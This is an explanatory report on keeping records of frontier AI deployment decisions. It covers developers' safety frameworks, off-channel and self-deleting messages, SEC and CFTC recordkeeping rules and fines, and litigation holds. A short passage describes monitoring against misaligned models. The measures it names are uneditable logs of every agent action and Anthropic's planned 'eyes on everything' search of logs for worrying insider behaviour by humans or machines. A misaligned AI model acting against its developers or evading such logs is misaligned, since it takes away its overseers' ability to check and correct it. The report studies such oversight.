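# Off-channel messages and record retention for AI deployment decisions

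## How a deployment decision leaves a record and how messages drop out of it

Record retention is the practice of keeping an organisation's documents and messages for a set time, so that others can later work out what the organisation did and why. It has recently become an issue for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for the term. Frontier developers regularly make deployment decisions, which are decisions to release an AI model, widen access to it, use it inside the company or change its safeguards. A regulator, a court or the company's own board may want to examine such a decision months or years later. They will have to rely on the decision record, which is everything the company has kept that shows what it decided, who decided it, on what evidence and over which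 objections.

A deployment decision leaves a record of formal paperwork, some of it public, and messages, which are much easier to lose. Staff write them on personal phones or in apps with a deletion timer, and many workplace chat tools delete old conversations on a schedule. In other industries, American securities regulators have fined financial firms for failing to record business messages, and judges have faulted Google over chats that were deleted automatically. The worry with AI developers is that an investigator will find the approval of a release but no trace of the argument that led to it.

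### From test results to sign-off

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework that describes how they decide to release a model, including which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

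The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit about paperwork than the other document described here. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model within the framework's scope. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which the model may have a dangerous capability. Staff compile the results, with any context needed to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies, outside evaluators or experts who attack the model to find its weaknesses.

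OpenAI must write a second document, the Safeguards Report, for a model that has crossed a threshold. In it OpenAI lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives the evidence that the safeguard works, estimates the remaining risk and notes any limitations in the information. The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

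OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the advisory group and the group's "decision and reasoning". For major deployments it also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. These promises would leave a good record of most of the process, but a weaker one of the final decision. The promised internal documentation doesn't extend beyond the advisory group's reasoning, and OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the group's participation. The published reasons cover the final decision, but they are written for outsiders. This hardly matters if the chief executive follows the group's recommendation, but if not, the fullest explanation may be in the messages executives sent one another that week.

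These steps may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the rewrite to Astra, a model that had come close to the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI seems to be moving towards more documentation. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would amount to a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries,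 though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Such a record would begin well before the model was ready for release.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the main document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. In-house experts draft the report, and the company solicits internal feedback on its weaknesses and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then receive both and make the final decision. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

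The feedback is probably the most valuable part of that bundle for a later reader, because a reviewer's written objection reaches the board along with the report it criticises. The schedule is more awkward, because models go into use between Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to look back at its decisions to use certain higher-risk models internally during those gaps and to discuss how it made them, so somebody has to be able to reconstruct those decisions. If a company on a six-month cycle used a chat tool that deleted everything after 90 days, it would be writing part of that account from formal papers and memory.

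OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, is an example of what reaches the public at the end of the process. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it reported that it believed Astra did meet that level, the first of its models to do so, and that release required stronger safeguards. A reader would need the internal reports and the discussion around them to learn how the assessment changed and who pressed for or resisted the change.

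A single model also involves several deployment decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated computing environments. Each move to the next stage is a deployment decision, and so is a later change to a filter. Under the 2025 framework, an incremental update counts as a covered deployment if its capabilities have risen significantly and unexpectedly. A routine change below that threshold might leave only a code change and a chat thread as its record.

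### Three ways for content to escape

An off-channel communication is a business message sent through an app, account or device that the organisation does not record, such as WhatsApp on a personal phone. The message may sit undeleted on that phone for years, but the organisation has no copy to search and may not know the message exists, so an investigator depends on the phone's owner to provide it.

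In ephemeral messaging, messages delete themselves after a set time. This can happen on a tool that the company chose, pays for and controls. An administrator sets a retention period, which is how long the company keeps a record, and the software deletes everything older regardless of subject, even messages about a failed safety test. In this case the company had the messages and could have kept them by changing a setting.

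A conversation that nobody wrote down leaves nothing to delete. It may have taken place in a corridor, on a phone call or in a meeting without minutes, and the only way to preserve it is for someone who was there to write a note. (A video call with automatic transcription is a written record for this purpose, and the transcript will have a retention period of its own.)

Some of the confusion between off-channel and ephemeral messages comes from messages that are both. An exchange on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is both if the deletion timer is on and the employer does not record the phone. With the timer off, it is only off-channel. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Capture, the automatic copying of messages into an archive that the sender cannot alter, works well against self-deletion on an approved tool because the archive keeps its copy after the tool deletes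 the original. It covers a personal phone only if the employer has set it up there, and it does not record spoken conversations. A strict ban on outside apps could make matters worse if it leads people to have sensitive conversations in person instead of on Signal.

AI developers already know record capture as a way to monitor their models. OpenAI's list of possible protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, includes logging every action of an AI agent in a database that nobody can edit. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), since replaced by a later version, went further. Anthropic planned an "eyes on everything" state for the point at which AI could greatly accelerate AI research. It would collect and keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for, among other things, worrying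 behaviour by insiders, human or machine. It is unclear from that wording whether two executives' messages about a launch date would count as a critical development activity.

### What goes missing with the messages

If a company followed its framework, an investigator without the missing messages still has the test scores in one report and the known limitations of the safeguards in another. For many decisions, that may be enough to judge whether the choice was sound.

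The messages mostly show who knew what, and when. A report's date does not prove that an executive read it before approving the release, but the executive's reply in a chat thread comes close to proving it. That evidence can distinguish a mistake from a risk that somebody took knowingly. Objections are also easily lost when they appear only in messages. An engineer may write to colleagues that a model is not ready but never repeat it in the formal review, perhaps because a manager changed the engineer's mind or because the engineer saw no point. The final paper may then include only a line about concerns that the team has addressed.

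Rejected alternatives also drop out of the record. Someone may have suggested waiting two weeks or starting with a smaller group of customers, but a person writing a memo in favour of one option has little reason to list the others. The real reason for the choice may be missing too. A memo gives the reason the company is prepared to defend, while the messages may reveal another, such as a competitor's launch or a promise to a large customer. If the messages would have revealed the same reason, losing them hurts the people who made the decision honestly, because they can no longer show that they did.

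Without messages, the memo itself is also harder to check. Its author usually has an interest in how the decision looks. An investigator can compare the memo with the raw test data, if those still exist, and can interview the people involved, but they will have forgotten some of what happened and have interests of their own. Messages from the time are useful because the people who wrote them were mostly trying to get work done and were not writing for an investigator.

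Outsiders can lack access to a company's messages even while its discussions are recent. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to supply embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access to its staff and systems. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four could see the company's internal Slack, where employees message one another, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

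*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo Research, one of the four, accepted. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms are weak evidence about what a regulator with legal powers could obtain when looking into a past release, because Apollo's task is to study how models behave in training and internal use.

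### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer is about to release a model. On day 0 an evaluator reports in the workplace chat, which deletes messages after 90 days, that a safeguard failed in 3 of 20 trials. On day 1 two executives message each other on Signal, with messages set to disappear after 7 days, and agree to release the model anyway and retest later. On day 2 one of them files a memo, which is kept permanently, describing the safeguards as adequate. An incident occurs on day 120, and on day 180 an investigator asks for the records. In the table, each deletion period runs from the day the message was sent, and we assume nobody made a copy.

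| Item | Written | Deleted | At the incident (day 120) | At the request (day 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report in workplace chat | Day 0 | Day 90 | Gone for 30 days | Gone for 90 days |
| Executives' agreement on Signal | Day 1 | Day 8 | Gone for 112 days | Gone for 172 days |
| Memo calling the safeguards adequate | Day 2 | Never | Survives | Survives |

Both sets of messages were gone before the incident, so an order to stop deleting would have saved neither, even if the company had issued it within a minute of the first alarm. The chat report disappeared because an administrator had once set the retention period to 90 days, and nobody had to act in bad faith. A longer retention period or a fuller memo would change the table.

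An investigator who has only the memo sees an orderly release in which somebody considered the safeguards and found them adequate. The memo omits the three failures and the fact that two executives went ahead after the evaluator had reported them. It also omits the plan to retest, so the investigator has no particular reason to ask whether the retest happened.

This does not show that the executives did wrong. Three failures in 20 trials is a rate of 15 per cent, but the sample is small, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. The executives may have had good reason to think that the trials were harsher than anything a real user would attempt, or that other safeguards would catch what this one missed. Their Signal exchange was their best defence if they gave those reasons in it, or the most damaging evidence in the case if they talked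 about a rival's launch date, and the memo does not show which they discussed.

A real investigation would probably find more, since the evaluator may remember the result and the test system may have kept its own logs. Investigators could use those logs to recover the figure of 3 in 20, but not to show that either executive knew of it on day 1.

### The legal terms

If the incident led to a lawsuit, the evaluator and the two executives would probably be custodians, people whose files and messages a party must preserve and search. The company's lawyers would issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter to a current or expected lawsuit. Somebody would have to switch off the 90-day setting and tell the executives to turn off their timers.

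Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. There had been no incident on day 8 or day 90, so the loss of the messages may not count as spoliation unless the company already had reason to expect litigation over the release or some law already required it to keep such messages.

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. A court may permit or require one, but would normally look for a breach of the duty to preserve first. In the example, the other side could end up with neither the messages nor an adverse inference.

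## The case for keeping every business message

If the company in the invented case had been required to keep its messages from the day staff sent them, the investigator would have had a much better chance of reading both conversations. American financial regulators impose roughly that requirement on the firms they supervise.

The first reason to keep every business message is that it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. Suppose a trader texts a colleague, "Fine, go at four." At the time, that could be about a trade or a cup of coffee. It becomes important three months later, when somebody notices that a share price jumped at four o'clock that day. If staff had to keep only the important messages, they would have to guess which trades an investigator will later question, before the messages are automatically deleted.

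A selective rule also gives the choice to the wrong person. The writer usually understands a message best but also has the most to lose if it is damaging. Imagine a firm whose staff send a million messages a year, 50 of which will matter to some later inquiry. If conscientious staff file 90 per cent of those 50, the inquiry gets 45. The missing five are more likely than the others to have embarrassed somebody, so the 45 will lean towards the firm's account of events, and the investigator can't tell by how much.

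Capturing every message means bankers no longer choose which ones to keep. An examiner can also simply check whether a banker's phone feeds the archive. Under a selective rule, the examiner would have to argue about which messages the banker should have recognised as significant.

Keeping a useless message is also an easier mistake to fix than deleting a useful one, because a firm can delete a message after a few years but usually can't recover one it has deleted. Storage is cheap, but a complete archive will contain a good deal about people's private lives, lawyers will have to search it, and staff may write less frankly if they know it exists.

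Supporters of full capture think it is justified despite those drawbacks where a regulator inspects firms routinely, before anyone suspects wrongdoing. Gurbir Grewal, then head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American securities regulator, made this point in the agency's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). He described record-keeping as central to the SEC's examinations as well as its enforcement. The ordinary duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit helps examiners less because it begins only when a lawsuit is expected.

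### What the rules require

SEC Rule 17a-4 comes closest to requiring firms to keep every business message. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. The current text is in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. A broker-dealer must preserve the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all those it sends "relating to its business as such". The rule expressly includes communications within the office, so it covers a note from one banker to another as well as an email to a client. Whether a message must be kept depends on its subject, regardless of which app carried it or who owns the phone.

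The firm must keep these communications for at least three years, and they must be easily accessible for the first two. A firm can therefore capture every message without storing it permanently. The same rule requires firms to keep some core books for six years and minute books for as long as the firm exists.

Rule 17a-4 also gives a firm two ways to protect the records in an electronic archive. The firm can store them only in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or it can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The audit trail must identify the person responsible, where applicable, and include enough information to recreate the original. An employee may then be able to alter a record, but the change will be visible and the firm can recover the earlier version. Under either option, the system must automatically verify that it is storing records completely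 and accurately, and it must have a backup or an equivalent. The firm must be ready to produce any record immediately when SEC staff ask for it.

Investment advisers, which advise clients on investments or manage money for them, have a narrower duty under SEC Rule 204-2. According to the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, an adviser must keep written communications on these subjects:

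- recommendations and advice, whether given or only proposed;
- the receipt, payment or delivery of money or securities;
- the placing or execution of orders to buy or sell;
- investment performance, including performance at a predecessor firm.

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, calls the categories on this list "narrow" in *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023) and contrasts the adviser rule, which dates from 1961, with the regime for broker-dealers. The rule's wording supports SIFMA on the main point, because the communications paragraph of Rule 204-2 has no general clause about the firm's business and doesn't mention messages within the office. Under that paragraph, two advisers would have no duty to keep texts to each other about a difficult colleague, but they probably would have to keep texts about whether to recommend a share.

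Advisers must keep their records longer, for at least five years from the end of the fiscal year in which they made the last entry. The standard of protection is looser, because the rule doesn't require an audit trail or an unerasable format. An adviser must limit access to electronic records, store a duplicate separately, and have procedures that reasonably safeguard the records against loss, alteration or destruction.

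Rule 204-2 requires advisers to keep messages, but one provision also requires them to record any decision to approve certain investments by their own staff, along with the reasons for it. A complete archive of messages might not contain those reasons, because the person who approved the investment might never have written them down.

The third regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and swaps. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. The CFTC's Rule 1.31 governs how firms keep records and for how long, while other CFTC regulations determine which records they must keep, as the agency explained in the Federal Register (2017). In the Federal Register (2015), the CFTC said that one of these, Regulation 1.35, covers telephone calls, voicemail, instant messages,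 chat rooms, email and mobile devices, and confirmed that text messages count.

The eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production* (Rule 1.31) generally requires firms to keep a record for five years from its creation. For most records of a swap, the five years begin when the swap ends, so a firm would have to keep a message about a ten-year swap for around 15 years. Firms need to keep required recordings of spoken communications for only one year. The rule doesn't prescribe a storage technology, but firms must have systems and controls that ensure the "authenticity and reliability" of their records, and an up-to-date list of the systems that hold them. A record also includes the data on how and when somebody created or modified it, so a chat saved without its times would be an incomplete record.

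| Rule | Who must comply | Messages covered | Minimum retention period | Protection for electronic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | All communications relating to the firm's business, including internal ones | 3 years | Time-stamped audit trail, or a format nobody can rewrite or erase |
| SEC Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers | Written communications on listed subjects | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year | Reasonable safeguards against loss, alteration or destruction |
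| CFTC Rule 1.31 | Firms with record-keeping duties under CFTC rules | Whatever other CFTC rules require | Usually 5 years; life of the swap plus 5 years; 1 year for spoken communications | Controls that ensure authenticity and reliability |

All these periods are much longer than the 90 days in the invented case. They also apply to business messages on personal phones, and the regulators' fines were mostly about those.

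### The JPMorgan settlements

The CFTC found out about JPMorgan's missing messages more or less by accident, while investigating some of the bank's trading. It had subpoenaed certain communications. According to the CFTC (2021), its staff then learned from messages supplied by a third party that JPMorgan traders had been using WhatsApp and personal texts. Some of the traders' messages fell within the subpoenas. When staff raised the matter, the bank said it already knew its employees had been doing this widely and for a long time.

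This is some of the best evidence for full capture. The CFTC had a specific suspicion, knew what to ask for and had the legal power to demand it. JPMorgan's answer was still incomplete, and the agency discovered this only because someone outside the bank was in the conversation and also had the messages. If everyone in the conversation had worked at JPMorgan, the messages might never have surfaced.

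JPMorgan settled with the SEC for $125 million and with the CFTC for $75 million on 17 December 2021. In the SEC case, the bank's broker-dealer subsidiary admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed securities business on their own devices, by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had preserved none of those messages. The CFTC's findings went back to at least July 2015 and covered thousands of business messages.

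JPMorgan had a written policy against off-channel business messages, but it made very little difference. The bank admitted to the SEC that the practice was firm-wide and that staff didn't conceal it. Managing directors and other senior supervisors took part, including the people whose job was to enforce the policy.

JPMorgan's admissions about investigations matter more for the argument. During that period, it often answered subpoenas and voluntary requests from SEC staff, in numerous investigations, without searching employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that its failures had kept evidence from SEC staff for long periods and sometimes permanently. Sanjay Wadhwa, then deputy director of enforcement, said that several investigations had suffered and that staff had to take extra steps to compensate.

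JPMorgan's subsidiary admitted the SEC's facts and acknowledged that it had broken the law, including the communications paragraph of Rule 17a-4, and had failed to supervise its employees reasonably. Besides the penalty, the SEC censured the firm and ordered it to commit no further violations. The firm agreed to hire a compliance consultant to review its policies on keeping messages found on personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke them. The review of how it dealt with violations was probably more useful, because the firm already had a rule that its own supervisors ignored.

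### The wider campaign

The SEC opened investigations into other financial firms because of what it found at JPMorgan. On 27 September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced charges against 15 broker-dealers and one affiliated investment adviser. The 16 firms admitted the facts in their orders and agreed to pay a total of more than $1.1 billion.

The firms gathered messages from the personal devices of only a sample of their staff, including senior and junior investment bankers and traders in debt and shares, according to the SEC announcement quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Hides Disqualification Waiver Order In High Profile Recordkeeping Release*. Sampling is a sensible way to establish that a practice is widespread, since a firm can hardly blame a few rogue employees if business messages turn up across a range of desks and ranks. It is less useful for working out how many messages a firm failed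 to keep, and it can't recover anything the phone's owner had already deleted.

Senior staff were again among those who broke the policies. A summary on JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' client notes, quotes the SEC's conclusion that they included dozens of managing directors across the firms, as well as senior supervisors responsible for putting the policies into practice.

On the same day, the CFTC (2022) announced its own settlements with 11 financial institutions, totaling $711 million. Bank of America paid the most, $100 million. Barclays, Citi, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS paid $75 million each, Nomura paid $50 million, Jefferies $30 million and Cantor Fitzgerald $6 million. The institutions admitted the facts in the orders, except that Bank of America and Nomura neither admitted nor denied certain findings. The CFTC found that each firm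 had failed to keep hundreds if not thousands of business messages, though its rules required firms to keep only some of the messages on unapproved apps.

The SEC's later settlements involved more firms but smaller sums. In August 2024, 26 broker-dealers and advisers agreed to pay $392.75 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Hits Dozens of Firms With $390 Million Penalty for Recordkeeping Failures*. Another 12 firms, nine of them advisers, settled for $63 million on 13 January 2025, a week before the presidential inauguration. White & Case, which reported the January settlements in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*, guessed correctly that the campaign was nearly over.

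| SEC settlements | Firms | Penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | More than $1.1 billion | About $69 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | About $15 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million | About $5 million |

These settlements add up to about $1.68 billion. The SEC's total for off-channel cases from fiscal 2022 onwards is $2.3 billion, so roughly $600 million came from other settlements. The SEC began with some of the largest banks in the world and later moved to a more mixed group, so the fall in the average doesn't prove that it became more lenient.

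The CFTC's penalties are separate. JPMorgan's $75 million and the $711 million from September 2022 total $786 million from 12 institutions. In a later statement that refers to a May 2023 settlement, the CFTC put its total since December 2021 at $1.091 billion from 18 institutions, so the six additional institutions must have paid about $305 million. The $1.091 billion is a minimum for the CFTC's whole campaign because it excludes any penalty imposed after that statement.

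### How the agencies set the penalties

These penalties don't seem to have been set per message. Counting JPMorgan, eight of the first 12 institutions the CFTC penalized paid exactly $75 million, although their employees are very unlikely to have sent the same number of texts. The CFTC seems to have given similar banks the same penalty. The SEC's penalties in September 2022 varied more, from $10 million to $125 million, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*.

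Wadhwa publicly outlined the factors SEC staff considered when they set these penalties, as JD Supra noted in a report on a case against one investment adviser. The facts of that case were among the worst in the campaign. The adviser's supervisors and senior officers had discussed its business on unapproved apps with colleagues, fund investors and others in the industry. The adviser had given itself the right to inspect employees' devices but didn't use it. Several senior officers had also set their phones to delete messages automatically, so even a later search of the phones might have found nothing.

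The SEC advertised self-reporting more than any other factor. Its 2021 announcement about JPMorgan included an email address for firms that thought they might have the same problem. In 2022 it again advised firms to report themselves and fix any deficiencies. Three of the 26 firms in August 2024 had reported themselves, as had one of the 12 in January 2025. The SEC said the January firm paid significantly less than it otherwise would have.

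There is a good reason to offer firms a large discount for reporting this offence themselves. A regulator can notice a suspicious trade in market data, but it can't see a text on a private phone. The CFTC found out about JPMorgan only because a third party told it. If detection depends on that sort of luck, a firm may well keep quiet unless the discount is large enough to change its mind. White & Case was not sure the discount was large enough. Its lawyers pointed out that firms that reported themselves had still paid significant penalties, admitted the same violations as everyone else and hired compliance consultants. They advised clients to speak to outside lawyers before deciding what to do.

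### Whether firms changed

Some firms changed their instructions. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines* reports that during the 2021 investigations, JPMorgan ordered traders, bankers, financial advisers and some branch employees to preserve the messages on their personal devices in case somebody needed to inspect them. The firms that settled in 2022 and 2024 had also begun to improve their compliance procedures by the time the SEC announced their penalties.

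This shows what firms told their staff, which may differ from what staff did. At JPMorgan, managing directors did what the bank's earlier policy prohibited. A second sample of phones, taken a year or two after the settlement and compared with the first, would be better evidence. The compliance consultants' reviews could have produced similar evidence, but a consultant can review a policy without counting the messages that violate it.

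The later settlements don't resolve the question either, because penalties come long after the conduct they punish. JPMorgan's SEC settlement came 13 months after the end of the period it covered. The 12 cases of January 2025 may therefore concern messages from well before the firms took the earlier fines seriously, so they don't necessarily show that three years of fines had failed to stop the practice.

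### The SEC turns against its own campaign

While the campaign was still running, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, both Republican appointees, dissented from a September 2024 action against Qatalyst Partners. White & Case summarises their main concern as the lack of any achievable way to comply. A firm could take reasonable steps and still be in breach, because it can't stop employees from ever sending a stray text. The commissioners argued that enforcement couldn't produce perfect compliance, and wanted the SEC to work with the industry and the public on a practical approach that respected privacy.

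Their objection leaves most of the case for capture intact. One can believe that a firm should archive everything on its own systems but shouldn't pay millions because a banker answered a client from an unapproved phone. Rule 17a-4 doesn't make that distinction, however. It requires a broker-dealer to preserve its business communications, with no exception for messages the firm missed despite a reasonable effort to capture them.

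By 2026, critics of the SEC's campaign over off-channel messages were running the agency. On 7 April, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), the SEC published its enforcement results for the previous fiscal year and disowned the campaign in them. The text, reproduced on CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties for off-channel messages since fiscal 2022, or about $24 million an action. The SEC grouped these with 13 other cases, seven about the registration of crypto firms and six about the legal definition of a dealer. It wrote that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and produced no benefit or protection for investors. It also said that they misinterpreted the law, used the agency's resources poorly and showed a bias towards the number of cases over their value.

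SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the agency was turning to the misconduct that does the greatest harm, particularly fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust. Uyeda welcomed the end of making policy through enforcement. In the release, the SEC also criticised an unprecedented rush to bring cases before the inauguration on 20 January 2025. Cooley reports that 58 per cent of the fiscal year's actions were brought before that date.

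The claim that the previous leadership misinterpreted the law is the weakest of these, at least as it applies to broker-dealers. Rule 17a-4 covers "all communications" relating to the business, and a WhatsApp message about a trade is plainly one. When the SEC made the claim, it didn't explain which provision its predecessors had misread. The claim is stronger for investment advisers, whose rule covers only certain subjects, so an investigator who counted every work-related text on an adviser's phone would count too many. The firms did admit breaking the rules, but they may have done so partly to end the investigations, and a settlement is not a court's ruling on what the rule means.

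The complaint about resources is harder to dismiss. The SEC pointed out that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, while an off-channel case needs a sample of phones and a firm that is willing to settle. An agency under pressure to show large annual totals might well prefer off-channel cases. We can't tell from these figures how much fraud went uninvestigated as a result.

### Whether missing records hide harm

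The SEC's statement that the cases identified no direct investor harm is probably accurate, but it is limited evidence that no investors were harmed. A regulator can prove that a firm failed to keep records without proving harm, so the SEC may have found none because it had no need to look. The missing messages are also among the records an investigator would use to look for harm. JPMorgan acknowledged that some of the evidence was permanently lost, so nobody can now establish whether it would have shown harm to a customer.

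People have used unrecorded channels to conceal things. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair in 2021, cited the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 as a case in which violations took place over unofficial channels. A 2021 CFTC complaint accused a trader named Gorman of making false or misleading statements to the agency's staff about deleting messages from a personal device after they had asked for the messages to be preserved. This was only an allegation when the CFTC filed it, but a trader would have little reason to mislead anyone about deleting harmless messages.

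These examples show that unrecorded messages sometimes hide wrongdoing, but not how often. The phone samples of September 2022 are a little more informative, and they support the SEC's new position. Investigators obtained business messages from bankers and traders at 16 firms, and the charges that followed were about record-keeping and supervision. If a large share of those messages had been evidence of fraud, we would expect at least some fraud charges too. This inference is limited because investigators were collecting messages to prove that they existed, and because the most incriminating messages were the most likely to have been deleted before the sample was taken. Unverified explanations from the people who deleted them can't fill that gap.

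A regulator that waits for proof of harm also creates a bad incentive, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a firm holds a message that would certainly lead to a $100 million penalty for fraud. Without the message, the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of proving the fraud by other means. Let *R* be the additional penalty for the missing record, and assume the regulator always notices that it is missing.

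- If the regulator punishes missing records only when it can also prove fraud, losing the message costs the firm 0.2 × (100 + *R*) million dollars on average. The loss stops being worthwhile only when *R* reaches $400 million.
- If the regulator punishes missing records regardless, the average cost is 0.2 × 100 + *R*, and *R* needs to be only $80 million.

A penalty that doesn't depend on proof of harm can therefore be much smaller than one that does and still deter a firm from destroying evidence. In practice, both penalties have to be larger because the regulator often won't notice that evidence is missing.

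This calculation fits a firm that knows what it is hiding, but most of the conduct in these cases looks closer to that of a banker who uses WhatsApp because a client does. JPMorgan's staff were open with one another about messaging this way. A smaller penalty, an approved app that clients are willing to use and occasional checks of phones might be enough to stop staff from using unapproved apps for convenience. The argument that missing messages could have contained anything would also justify a fine of any size against any firm.

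So it seems reasonable to punish missing records without proof of harm, but the size of the penalty should depend on how the firm lost them. JPMorgan frequently didn't search the phones even when it had subpoenas, and the adviser with self-deleting messages never used its right of inspection. Neither can claim that compliance was impossible. Peirce and Uyeda's objection is much stronger for a firm that supplied a recorded app, checked that people used it, disciplined those who didn't and still missed some texts. The average penalty of $24 million per action doesn't show how many of the 95 actions involved each kind of firm.

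### The rules after the campaign

The SEC changed its approach to enforcement, but as of 16 July 2026 Rule 17a-4 still required broker-dealers to keep all business communications. Rule 204-2 placed a narrower duty on advisers as of 8 July. The CFTC's Rule 1.31 was also in force in June 2026, and the code lists no amendment to it since 2017.

White & Case had expected the SEC to keep charging firms over missing messages when it was already pursuing them for something else. It cited a settlement, announced on the same day as the 12 settlements of January 2025, in which two Robinhood broker-dealers agreed to pay $45 million over failures in areas ranging from cybersecurity and identity theft to off-channel messages. Under that approach, a firm with no other problems is less likely to be charged over a lost text. But a broker-dealer that stopped archiving its staff's business messages would still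 be breaking Rule 17a-4, and a future commission with different priorities could charge it.

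## The case for preserving messages once a lawsuit is foreseeable

Broker-dealers must archive a business message from the day it is sent. Most American companies have no such general duty and may delete their chats after a year, a week or an hour. On a more permissive view of retention, they should keep that freedom until they can foresee a lawsuit. From then on, a company must keep anything that may matter to the case, and a court can punish it for failing to do so.

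Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California endorsed both halves of this view in his 2023 ruling on Google's deleted chats in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. He wrote that Google had been "perfectly free" to give its chat service "any retention period of its choosing", but he objected to how Google ran the service after the plaintiffs had sued.

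Preserving messages only once a lawsuit is foreseeable costs much less than archiving them permanently. In the Google Play case, the litigation hold covered about 360 people at a company with more than 100,000 employees, and only about 40 of the 360 were custodians. Employees outside the hold could go on deleting their messages. The opposing party also does much of the work of checking compliance, and it has a strong motive to notice when an important executive seems to have sent no chats for two years.

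### How Rule 37(e) works

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a judge in a federal civil case may do when a party loses electronic information. The current version took effect on 1 December 2015. Before then, the regional appeals courts disagreed about whether a careless loss was enough for an adverse inference, and Practical Law (2016) describes the amendment as an attempt to set a uniform federal standard. The rule applies only to electronic information. A shredded notebook still falls under the older case law, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*.

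A judge first asks whether the party had a duty to preserve the information. That duty comes from case law and begins when litigation is under way or reasonably foreseeable. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to information a company lost before then, whatever the reason.

If a party had a duty to preserve messages, the judge asks whether it took reasonable steps to do so. The test is objective, so good intentions don't help a company that did too little. The committee that drafted the rule noted that it "does not call for perfection" and that judges should consider a party's resources and experience with litigation. A judge can therefore expect more of a company with a large legal department than of a small shop.

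A judge can act under Rule 37(e) only if the lost information also can't be recovered or obtained from another source. If a company deletes a chat but the recipient still has a copy, or a technician can recover it from a backup, the judge can't impose anything under the rule, even if the company meant to destroy the chat. The judge may still be able to punish the attempt under other powers.

After that, the outcome depends on prejudice and intent. Prejudice means the loss has harmed the other side's case. If the judge finds prejudice, the rule allows measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. The judge might let the jury hear evidence about the deletion, or stop the company from presenting its own evidence on the same subject.

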